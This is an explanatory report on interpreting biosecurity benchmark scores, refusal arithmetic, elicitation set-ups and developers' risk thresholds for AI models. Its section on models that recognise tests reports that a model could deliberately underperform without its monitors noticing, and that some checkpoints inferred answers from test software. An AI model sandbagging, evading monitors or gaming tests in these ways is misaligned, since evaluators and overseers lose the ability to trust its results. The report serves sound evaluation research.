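Finally, a reader should check how many times the evaluator ran the test and how it combined the results. SecureBio averages ten or more runs, and Reflection AI pools three. OpenAI reports some tasks as pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and others as pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 30% of the time would average 30% on pass@1 and 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% on pass@4. Refusals and the computing budget can change a score just as much, but they depend on how the evaluator set up the model rather than on the test.

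### Why published VCT scores disagree

These checks explain much of the confusion about VCT in 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-5.5 at about 52% and credits SecureBio, whose test of the pre-release version gave 52.0%.

The range of 55 to 61% for "the latest models" in the Hindustan Times is harder to trace, because the article names no models, format or source. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a leaderboard page, lists xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking at 61.0%, which matches the top of the range. The page describes VCT as a text benchmark, and xAI had used a text-only version for the earlier Grok 4. The upper end of the range may therefore come from a text-only run, but the match could be a coincidence.

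SecureBio's own results also suggest that the range comes from a different version or set-up of the test. In April 2026, GPT-5.5's 52.0% was the highest score among the leading models SecureBio had tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's next flagship about 54% when run without Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as coding agents. Even that later record is below the bottom of the newspaper's range. Models SecureBio hadn't tested could have scored higher, but the range isn't evidence that any particular model beats GPT-5.5.

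The article's comparison between people and models also mixes model generations. Its 28% for novices with AI help is the 27.7% that Zhang and colleagues measured, and those novices worked mostly with models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 55 to 61% comes from newer models working alone. Some of the gap therefore comes from progress between generations, not from people using the models badly. The 44% that o3 scored in the multiple-response format is a fairer comparison, and it cuts the gap roughly in half.

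Two lists can disagree about a single model's score by more than the gap between o1 and o3. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on VCT, while Anterola and colleagues list it at about 38%. TakeoverBench's figures for o1 and o3 match SecureBio's multiple-response scores. Anterola and colleagues drew on several kinds of source, including system cards and SecureBio, and they list GPT-5 at about 41%, below the older o3. Mixing test formats or set-ups could explain both the disagreement over Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5's position below o3. Until someone traces the two Claude Opus 4.5 scores to their original tests, neither is a safe basis for ranking it against another developer's model.

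| Source of the figure | Model | VCT score | Known details of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 card, in Reed and colleagues | o1 and o3 | 59% and 59% | Early question set, single answer |
| SecureBio, in Reed and colleagues | o1 and o3 | 35% and 44% | Multiple-response |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 322 questions with images, multiple-response, ten or more runs |
| Reflection AI | Beam | 52% | 107 text-only questions, multiple-response, three runs |
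| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Without Codex |
| LLM Stats | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61.0% | Described as a text benchmark |
| TakeoverBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | Format not given |
| Anterola and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 38% | Format not given |
| Hindustan Times | "The latest models" | 55 to 61% | Format and models not given |

Scores from a single evaluator can also shift between reports. In April, SecureBio gave the pre-release GPT-5.5 53.2% on World-Class Biology. It later reported 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The released model may have been better than the pre-release version, or SecureBio may have run it with different software. Subtracting the April score from 68% would overstate the improvement between the two models, giving about 15 points instead of nine.

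### ProtocolQA with open answers

OpenAI's written-answer version of ProtocolQA uses 108 of the original multiple-choice questions. OpenAI describes this version as harder and more realistic. A list of options can reveal the error, since a model may recognise the right correction without being able to think of it.

Three reports from spring 2025 give results for ProtocolQA, but they didn't all use the same test. The version in OpenAI's o3 card required written answers, while Google and Anthropic used ProtocolQA as part of LAB-Bench. A lower score for o3 therefore would not have shown that it was the weaker model. The expert baseline of 54% applies only to the written version, and all the models in the GPT-5.5 card scored below it.

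OpenAI handled this change much better than the one to VCT. Reed and colleagues praise the o3 card's clear explanation that OpenAI had modified ProtocolQA. Altering a benchmark can improve it, and a developer that explains the change lets readers avoid a false comparison.

### How large a difference has to be

Once two scores come from the same test, the remaining question is whether the gap between them could be chance. SecureBio's results for o1 and o3 make a good example. Suppose each model answered all 322 questions once, and treat the two runs as independent. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

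SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

1. For o3, 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464.
2. For o1, 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.
3. The sum is 0.4739. Divided by 322 it is 0.00147, and the square root is 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 7.5 points.

The gap is therefore 9 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 16.5. Zero lies outside the interval, so o3 was probably better, but the improvement could be slight or large. The same formula gives a margin of 7.6 points for two scores of 59%, so the equal scores in OpenAI's card don't show that the models were equal.

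The result depends heavily on the number of questions, but Reed and colleagues don't report it for the 35% and 44% scores. If the scores came from only the 101 questions without images, the standard error would be 6.9 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 22, so the nine-point gap would be inconclusive.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison looks at each question in turn. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't show which is better. Let *b* be the share that only o3 answered correctly and *c* the share that only o1 did. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

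SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

Suppose o3 alone was right on 14% of the questions (45) and o1 alone on 5% (16). These shares are invented but fit the published scores. The standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the interval narrows to 4 to 14 points. The evidence for o3 is much stronger, although neither score has changed. Readers can't do this calculation from two averages, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results by question, or at least *b* and *c*.

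Repeated runs help less than they seem to. Reflection AI ran its 107 VCT questions three times and pooled the 321 attempts. That is almost exactly the number of questions in the original VCT, but the test still contains only 107 different problems. Anyone who treated the attempts as 321 separate questions would calculate a margin of 5.5 points for Beam's score, when the true margin could be as large as 9.5. With *k* runs of *n* questions, the squared standard error is

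SE² = (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*,

where *B* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions and *W* how much its answers vary between runs of the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. Take *B* = 0.17 and *W* = 0.08, again invented values, for a model that scores 52% on 322 questions. The standard error falls from 2.8 points with one run to 2.4 with ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.3.

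Related questions cause a similar problem. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three about each of 52 protocols. A model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three questions wrong. At a score of 36%, the margin of error is 7.5 points if all the questions are independent and 13 points if each set of three counts as one question.

### Private tests and saturated tests

Private tests are often small. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included 33 unpublished questions on biological weapons and the steps of making one. At a score of 70%, the margin is

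1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/33) = 0.156,

or about 16 points either way. A single question is worth three points. For two models that both score around 70%, the margin on the difference is about 22 points without pairing, so the test could miss a very large improvement.

The simple formula can also give impossible values when a score is close to 100%. A model that answers 32 of 33 questions correctly scores 97%, and the formula gives an interval that extends to 103%. The Wilson interval, which *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* uses for its accuracy figures, stays between 0% and 100%. For 32 out of 33, it runs from 85% to 99%.

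Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether the 33 questions in Anthropic's private test ask for facts or for planning, or whether a good answer is a summary or a detailed technical instruction. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the test on a rival's model. A private score can still show whether a developer's new model improves on its last one, if the questions and set-up stay the same, but it can't rank that model against a competitor's.

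A small margin over a threshold can be due to chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on a private test of tacit laboratory knowledge, "just above" the expert consensus of 80%. Even if the expert figure were exact, the test would need roughly 2,000 questions to distinguish a lead of 1.67 points from chance. It is safer to conclude that the model performs at about the level of the expert baseline.

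Saturation hides differences in another way. If a test has 100 questions, of which 80 are easy for every strong model and five have wrong answers in the key, only 15 can separate the models. If one model gets 12 of those right and another gets six, their scores are 92% and 86%. The better model solved twice as many of the hard problems, but its lead is only six points, which is within the margin of error for two independent runs. A tie near the top of a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

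### The STREAM reporting standard

Most of these checks fail because a system card leaves out a detail that its developer knows. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

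| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test relates to, results that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | Number and type of questions, scoring method, quality checks, details of human or model graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
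| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they worked and scored, or why there is no human baseline |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, evidence that would have changed it, forecasts, time for review before release, disagreements |

STREAM covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every criterion with a test that has little to do with making a weapon, though readers could at least see that easily. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, for which McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance.

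Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most evaluations, two analysts separately judged each criterion, then settled disagreements with the third author. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three authors had helped write the standard, so this was not an independent test of whether its criteria are the right ones.

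Of the 23 criteria counted in this comparison, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No single report came close to meeting all 16 at least in part. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, while its account of a set of long written questions met eight of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was five of 19. The companies often missed different criteria. For VCT, only Google gave confidence intervals and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline, so each company could have improved its report by adopting a rival's practice.

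None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of them:

- *A sample question.* Without one, readers of a private test have only the developer's description to judge it by.
- *Full details of elicitation.* Without them, a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model.
- *Conditions that would have changed the conclusion.* Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests. But it didn't state which combination of results would have led it to a different judgement of the model's risk.

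The missing conditions are the most serious of the three. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative set of results, which the company could later revise.

The main objection to fuller reporting is that some details, such as how evaluators drew out dangerous answers, could help an attacker. Publication can also spoil a test, because questions that appear online may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. Leaks are a realistic concern. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

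STREAM lets a developer leave a hazardous detail out of its report and still meet the criterion if it shows the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. For sample questions, the developer can hide the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI has done. Publishing one question also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark.

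This answers most of the objection, since the number of questions, the answer format, the number of runs and the source of a human baseline do not help an attacker. It works less well for elicitation, where the reader has to trust the third party. The third party needs enough access and time to check the work, and enough independence to publish an unfavourable statement.

There is little public sign that developers have adopted STREAM by name. Two SecureBio staff helped write it, but in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio aims to follow different guidelines, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Some newer reports do include the kinds of details STREAM calls for, though STREAM may not be the reason. Reflection AI gives its scoring formula, its number of runs and the names of its grading models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning. Its card for GPT-5.5 sets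 thresholds for several individual tests, including a 30-point jump in biochemistry scores that would have prompted further investigation. But that card doesn't make clear whether its 350 virology questions have one correct answer or several, so readers can't tell whether 22.1% is the right expert score for comparison.

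## Checking which version of the model was tested and how hard it was pushed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses VCT's multiple-response format, which makes its results easier to compare with SecureBio's. But the card reports three scores for GPT-6 Astra on this test. OpenAI got 55.78% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.11% when it counted them as right. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, left refusals out, and got 57.8%. A rival model that scored 60% would be ahead of GPT-6 Astra or behind it, depending on which score a reader used.

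The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with American and Chinese rivals in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The appendix lists the safeguards, prompts, budgets and servers behind the scores, which readers need to know to interpret such figures.

### Versions with and without safeguards

Developers often keep a version of a model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic call it "helpful-only", and SecureBio calls it "railfree". Testing this version gives the most direct view of capability because it also runs without system-level safeguards. Evaluators can instead test the ordinary model with only its system-level safeguards off, though that model can still refuse requests, or they can test the product as the public gets it.

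Anthropic used two of these versions to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which doesn't show whether it could have done so. The helpful-only version fell well below the level of capability needed, which is evidence that the model's ability is limited.

Safeguards can completely change how often a model refuses requests while hardly changing its knowledge. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying parameters. When asked for help evading DNA order screening, the railfree variant refused no requests, an early variant without system-level classifiers refused 2.1%, and the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. The four variants SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62% on VCT, excluding refused questions.

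A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-6 Astra on a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of predicting which cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Refusals evidently didn't limit these scores, and the small differences may be due to chance.

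For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off. It left model-level safeguards on for every model, including GLM-5.2. When it tested the safeguards themselves, it used the American models as the public gets them. It added no filter to GLM-5.2, because a person who downloads the model doesn't get one.

The American models' capability scores come from versions the public can't use, whereas GLM-5.2 was tested in a version anyone can download.

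Even the public version of a model can come in several forms. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) includes safety rules. Developers who connect to the model directly may not use that prompt. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but it has fewer biology and cyber safeguards and is available only to verified organisations.

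### The arithmetic of refusals

A refusal is a missing answer, and evaluators can treat it in three ways. A model might, for instance, refuse 20% of the questions and get half of the rest right.

1. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.
2. If the evaluator drops the refused questions, it scores 50%.
3. If the model knew every answer that it refused to give, it could reach 40% + 20% = 60%.

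If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, its true score is between (1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, a range of width *r*. For a model that refuses 20% and answers half of the rest correctly, the range is 40% to 60%. A rival that refuses nothing and scores 45% falls inside that range, so the test can't rank the two models, however many questions it has. With 322 questions, sampling error widens the range to roughly 35% to 65%.

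OpenAI publishes both ends of the range for GPT-6 Astra on four tests. The middle column below is calculated from those two values, assuming every refusal scored zero in OpenAI's unadjusted figure.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
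| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The way refusals are scored determines whether GPT-6 Astra passes the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, but makes no difference to whether it passes on three of the tests. OpenAI warns that some of its reported scores jumped mostly because the model refuses more than its predecessors did, not because it knows more. A reader who compared only the refusal-adjusted scores of two OpenAI models could mistake better safety training for a rise in capability.

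Dropping the refused questions assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered. This is doubtful because developers train models to refuse the most hazardous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less, so comparing the two gives a rare check on how refusals affect scores. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's percentages correspond to 38 right answers, or 54 with refusals counted as right. Infobae reports 78.3% and 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6, which correspond to 47 and 51. Refusals therefore fell from 16 to four, so GPT-Rosalind-6 apparently answered 12 questions that GPT-6 Astra had refused. It also got nine more right. If its other answers were the same, GPT-6 Astra could have correctly answered about three-quarters of those 12 questions. One test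 of 60 questions can't establish a general rate, but here counting refusals as right came closer to the model's actual ability than counting them as wrong.

When a model refuses very often, the range becomes too wide to be useful. After correcting for different refusal rates, SecureBio found the pre-release GPT-5.5 on par with leading models on ABLE, a protein-design task, but the many refusals limited further analysis. The non-profit SaferAI could not finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

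### Reasoning effort, tools, tokens and attempts

Even a prompt with no information about the subject can change a score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, a short exact answer and a statement of confidence. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The five models CAISI compared are less than four points apart on each of the three mathematics tests, so the prompt changed scores by more than the gap between any two models. If CAISI had left it out and the other models' scores had stayed the same, GLM-5.2 would have come last on all three.

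Most current models can also use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer before they answer. Developers usually offer this as a setting. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at the maximum setting, as Z.ai recommends. A result at a low setting shows only what the model can do with little computation, so it isn't comparable to a rival model's best result.

For agentic tasks, the evaluator also has to choose the software that lets the model use tools, and a point at which to stop. CAISI ran most of its agentic tests with one simple program, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. It limited the work by tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write:

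weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads a million distinct tokens. Each step sends much of the earlier conversation to the model again, so the total input comes to 15 million tokens. The weighted sum is 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000, which uses nearly all of the million that CAISI allowed on two of its tests. Another evaluator might describe the same run as using 400,000 tokens, or 15 million. A token budget therefore means little unless the evaluator says which tokens count toward it.

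CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. Its scores for different models can be compared with each other, but not with those in developers' announcements. Small errors in a card can also seriously mislead anyone who wants to repeat a test. For example, Anthropic corrected one passage in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

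Extra tools and agents usually help, but how much depends on the task. In the corrected World-Class Biology result for GPT-6 Astra, web search added at most 2.4 points. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% with several agents. Tools can help far more when a task requires calculation or software, as Laurent and colleagues found for DNA sequences.

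Repeated attempts can also raise a score through methods other than pass@4. For the GPT-Rosalind-6 score of 78.3%, OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would average 60% on single attempts but about 87% or more with this method. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, OpenAI combines five attempts and gives full credit for a flaw if any of them achieves complete control. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% this way. CAISI instead reports the share of intermediate steps that a model completes, with a limit of 300 messages per task, so its ExploitBench scores for other models can't be ranked against that 100%.

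### Checkpoints, hosts and numerical precision

Outside evaluators who test before a release usually receive a checkpoint, a saved state of the model that may not be the final one. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for the one that OpenAI described as the representative launch candidate. OpenAI notes that the scores for older models in its GPT-6 Astra card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch, so they may differ from the scores reported then.

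A product can also change after release without getting a new name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results stayed level between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Reports of refusal rates should therefore give the test date as well as the model name.

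For open-weight models, test results can also depend on who runs the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It cautions that tests through a company's service could give different results, especially on safeguards, since a host can add filters. A refusal rate measured on a hosted service would be weak evidence of how often a copy run by an attacker at home would refuse.

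Whoever runs the model also chooses its numerical precision. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This takes about half the memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which can lower performance. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai appears to use it for its own customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests, one on science and one on mathematics. This is good evidence against a serious error in the set-up, but weaker evidence about long agentic tasks, where small losses could accumulate over hundreds of steps.

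### What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is fairly specific about elicitation. It names the tools for most of the design tests, such as a Python environment and web search, and says which results come from a helpful-only version. But the two halves of its biology assessment use different versions. OpenAI used the ordinary version and adjusted for refusals when testing whether the model could help a novice. It added a helpful-only version when testing whether the model could help an expert create a new threat.

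In the card, OpenAI calls the refusal-adjusted scores a "conservative upper bound" and the evaluations as a whole a "lower bound". Both can be true, because the adjustment sets an upper bound only on the capability that refusals hid. OpenAI acknowledges that more prompting, longer runs or further training could bring out more capability.

Anthropic also reports results for both the helpful-only and fully trained models, and it publishes corrections to its settings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but not in biology. The evidence on Google is older. Its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three in which Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation. Z.ai publishes recommended settings for GLM-5.2, which CAISI followed. It publishes no results of its own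 on cyber capabilities or safeguards from which readers could judge how hard it pushed the model.

Outside testers can make up for some of this if they get the right versions and enough time. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days but had OpenAI's updated launch candidates for only the last seven. It had both railfree and safeguarded variants and chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance.

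The UK AI Security Institute examined how well people could oversee GPT-6 Astra by reading its reasoning. It did not complete its agentic tests and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. In its long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. By contrast, CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, and it published its assessment 22 days after the model's release.

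Some evaluators will soon get much deeper access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire see some of the same checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data as its own researchers. They study whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch them if they don't. The announced plans don't extend the same access to biology evaluators.

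### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It could hold back on a capability test or refuse more carefully than usual on a safeguards test, and either would make it look less hazardous than it is. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

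OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. Those tests pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show whether it would do so without being pushed. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic looked directly for deliberate underperformance in Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that Opus 4.6 had considered either. This check would miss any underperformance that left no sign in the transcripts.

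A model can also pick up clues that raise its score. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, some interim checkpoints inferred the number of right answers to each question from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI has retired that test. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent BrowseComp run. After Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got eight of those questions right, so the score barely changed.

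Nobody can yet reliably measure how much test recognition affects scores, so readers can't account for it by adding a few points to the margin of error. A high score is still good evidence of capability if the test has no leaks, but a low score from a model that often recognises tests is weaker evidence that the capability is absent, particularly if nobody has checked the transcripts.

### When a difference in set-up rules out a ranking

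For each difference, a reader needs to ask which model it favours and by how much. Let *D* be the lead of the higher-scoring model, *M* the sampling margin on that lead, and *S* the most that the difference in set-up could have added to it. The ranking stands if

*D* − *S* > *M*.

Suppose one model scores 62% and another 50% on the same 322 questions. The lead is 12 points, and the margin of error without pairing is 7.6. If only the first model had web search, and search adds 2.4 points, as it may have on World-Class Biology, the remaining lead of 9.6 points still exceeds the margin. If instead only the first model had a prompt that added 10 points, the remaining lead of 2 points is too small to support the ranking. These values of *S* come from other tests, so they are guesses here. The best estimate comes from running the same models on the same test with and without the search or prompt.

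If nobody can put an upper limit on *S*, the scores can't be used to rank the models unless the set-up favoured the model that came second. In that case, removing the advantage could only increase the first model's lead.

| Difference between the two results | What to do |
|---|---|
| Different refusal rates, both published | Use the full range for each model, and rank them only if the ranges don't overlap after adding the sampling margin |
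| Refusals counted in different ways, refusal rates unknown | Don't rank |
| Helpful-only version against the public product | Don't rank on capability unless the product's refusal rate is known, and never rank on refusals |
| Different effort, tools, budget or attempts, effect measured | Widen the interval by the measured effect |
| The same differences, effect not measured | Don't rank, unless the model with the weaker set-up is ahead |
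| Early checkpoint against released model | Widen the interval for capability, and don't rank on refusals |
| Lower numerical precision, published results reproduced | Widen the interval slightly for long tasks |
| Set-up not described | Don't rank |

The line on checkpoints is based on SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A new configuration raised refusals on one test from 2.1% to 100%, while VCT scores stayed within about three points. A checkpoint from much earlier in training could also differ more in capability.

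CAISI's comparison meets this standard for cyber capabilities. The American models still had their model-level safeguards, so any remaining refusals would have lowered their scores. Even so, the strongest of them scored higher than GLM-5.2.

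## Comparing risk thresholds that are worded differently

In November 2025, Google assessed its new model Gemini 3 Pro as below its threshold for biological and similar weapons. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with the stronger protections it had first applied to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as "High" in biology. Each company judged its model against its own definition of a dangerous capability, so these assessments don't show which model was most capable or that Gemini 3 Pro was the least dangerous.

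### The wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI describes High as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical as opening unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it enables novices to create known threats by giving them meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

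This wording may change. Constantin reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI still used the existing framework's levels for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. Anyone who quotes an OpenAI label should therefore say which version of the framework it comes from.

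Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its lower biological threshold, which the company's system cards call CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The upper threshold, CB-2, covers models that can stand in for scarce human expertise. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use such a model to develop and deploy a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. If the team had only the best AI models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this.

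Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called "CBRN uplift level 1". According to Anterola and colleagues, a model reaches this level if its help to people with few or moderate resources would raise the expected harm "at severe scale" in the company's reference scenarios.

Other developers define their thresholds differently. Meta's framework of February 2025 rated a model Critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and High if it gave significant uplift towards one without enabling it. xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on behaviour instead of capability, accepting a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A model with extensive knowledge of virology could meet that limit by reliably refusing such queries. In China, Shanghai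 AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk.

The table splits each threshold into parts. "Judgement" means the developer weighs the evidence as a whole, and no single test result is decisive.

| Threshold | Who gets help, and with what | Baseline | What has to be true | Evidence | What follows |
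|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices, known threats | Tools of 2021 | Capability: the help enables them to create the threat | Judgement, with indicative scores on some tests | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, new threats, or a model working alone | Not stated | Capability: the expert succeeds, or the model needs no person | Judgement | Safeguards during development too |
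| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training, known weapons | Not stated | Capability: significant help to obtain and deploy a weapon | Judgement | "ASL-3" protections, including filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded teams, new weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Capability: the model replaces a rare specialist | Judgement | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
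| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Not stated in the threshold sentence | Outcome: more expected harm at severe scale | Judgement | Stronger protections |
| Meta (2025), High and Critical | Depends on the scenario | Other available means, for Critical | Outcome: progress towards a catastrophic scenario | Judgement | No release at High, a halt to development at Critical |
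| xAI (2025) | Anyone who asks restricted questions | None | Behaviour: the model answers | At least one answer in 20 | Not acceptable for release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), yellow and red lines | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario | Early warning, or intolerable risk | Tests and judgement | Controlled release at yellow, suspension at red |

### How one model can get different labels

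Suppose, using invented figures, that five in 1,000 determined novices could make a known biological agent with a new model's help. Four in 1,000 could do so with AI models that are already free, and one in 1,000 could have done so with the tools of 2021.

Compared with OpenAI's baseline, the model multiplies the number of successful novices by five, so there is a good case for rating it High. Compared with the free models, it increases the number by only a quarter. A developer that compares its model with recent rivals, as Reflection AI does, could reasonably report no material change. Google's threshold also requires an estimate of how many people would try and how much harm would follow, so the model might not reach it even though novices do better.

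The developers could also disagree about High itself, since 995 of the 1,000 novices still fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the wording doesn't settle whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the first reading would require one success and the second would require 10,000. "Significantly" in Anthropic's threshold and "severe" in Google's are similarly open to interpretation. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used such words without measurable conditions.

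OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also covers deploying it. A model that helped with creation but not deployment could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. "Catastrophic" also varies in meaning. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths, while Anthropic uses the word for the most extreme harms and handles the statutory meaning separately. A model can therefore stay below a company's threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

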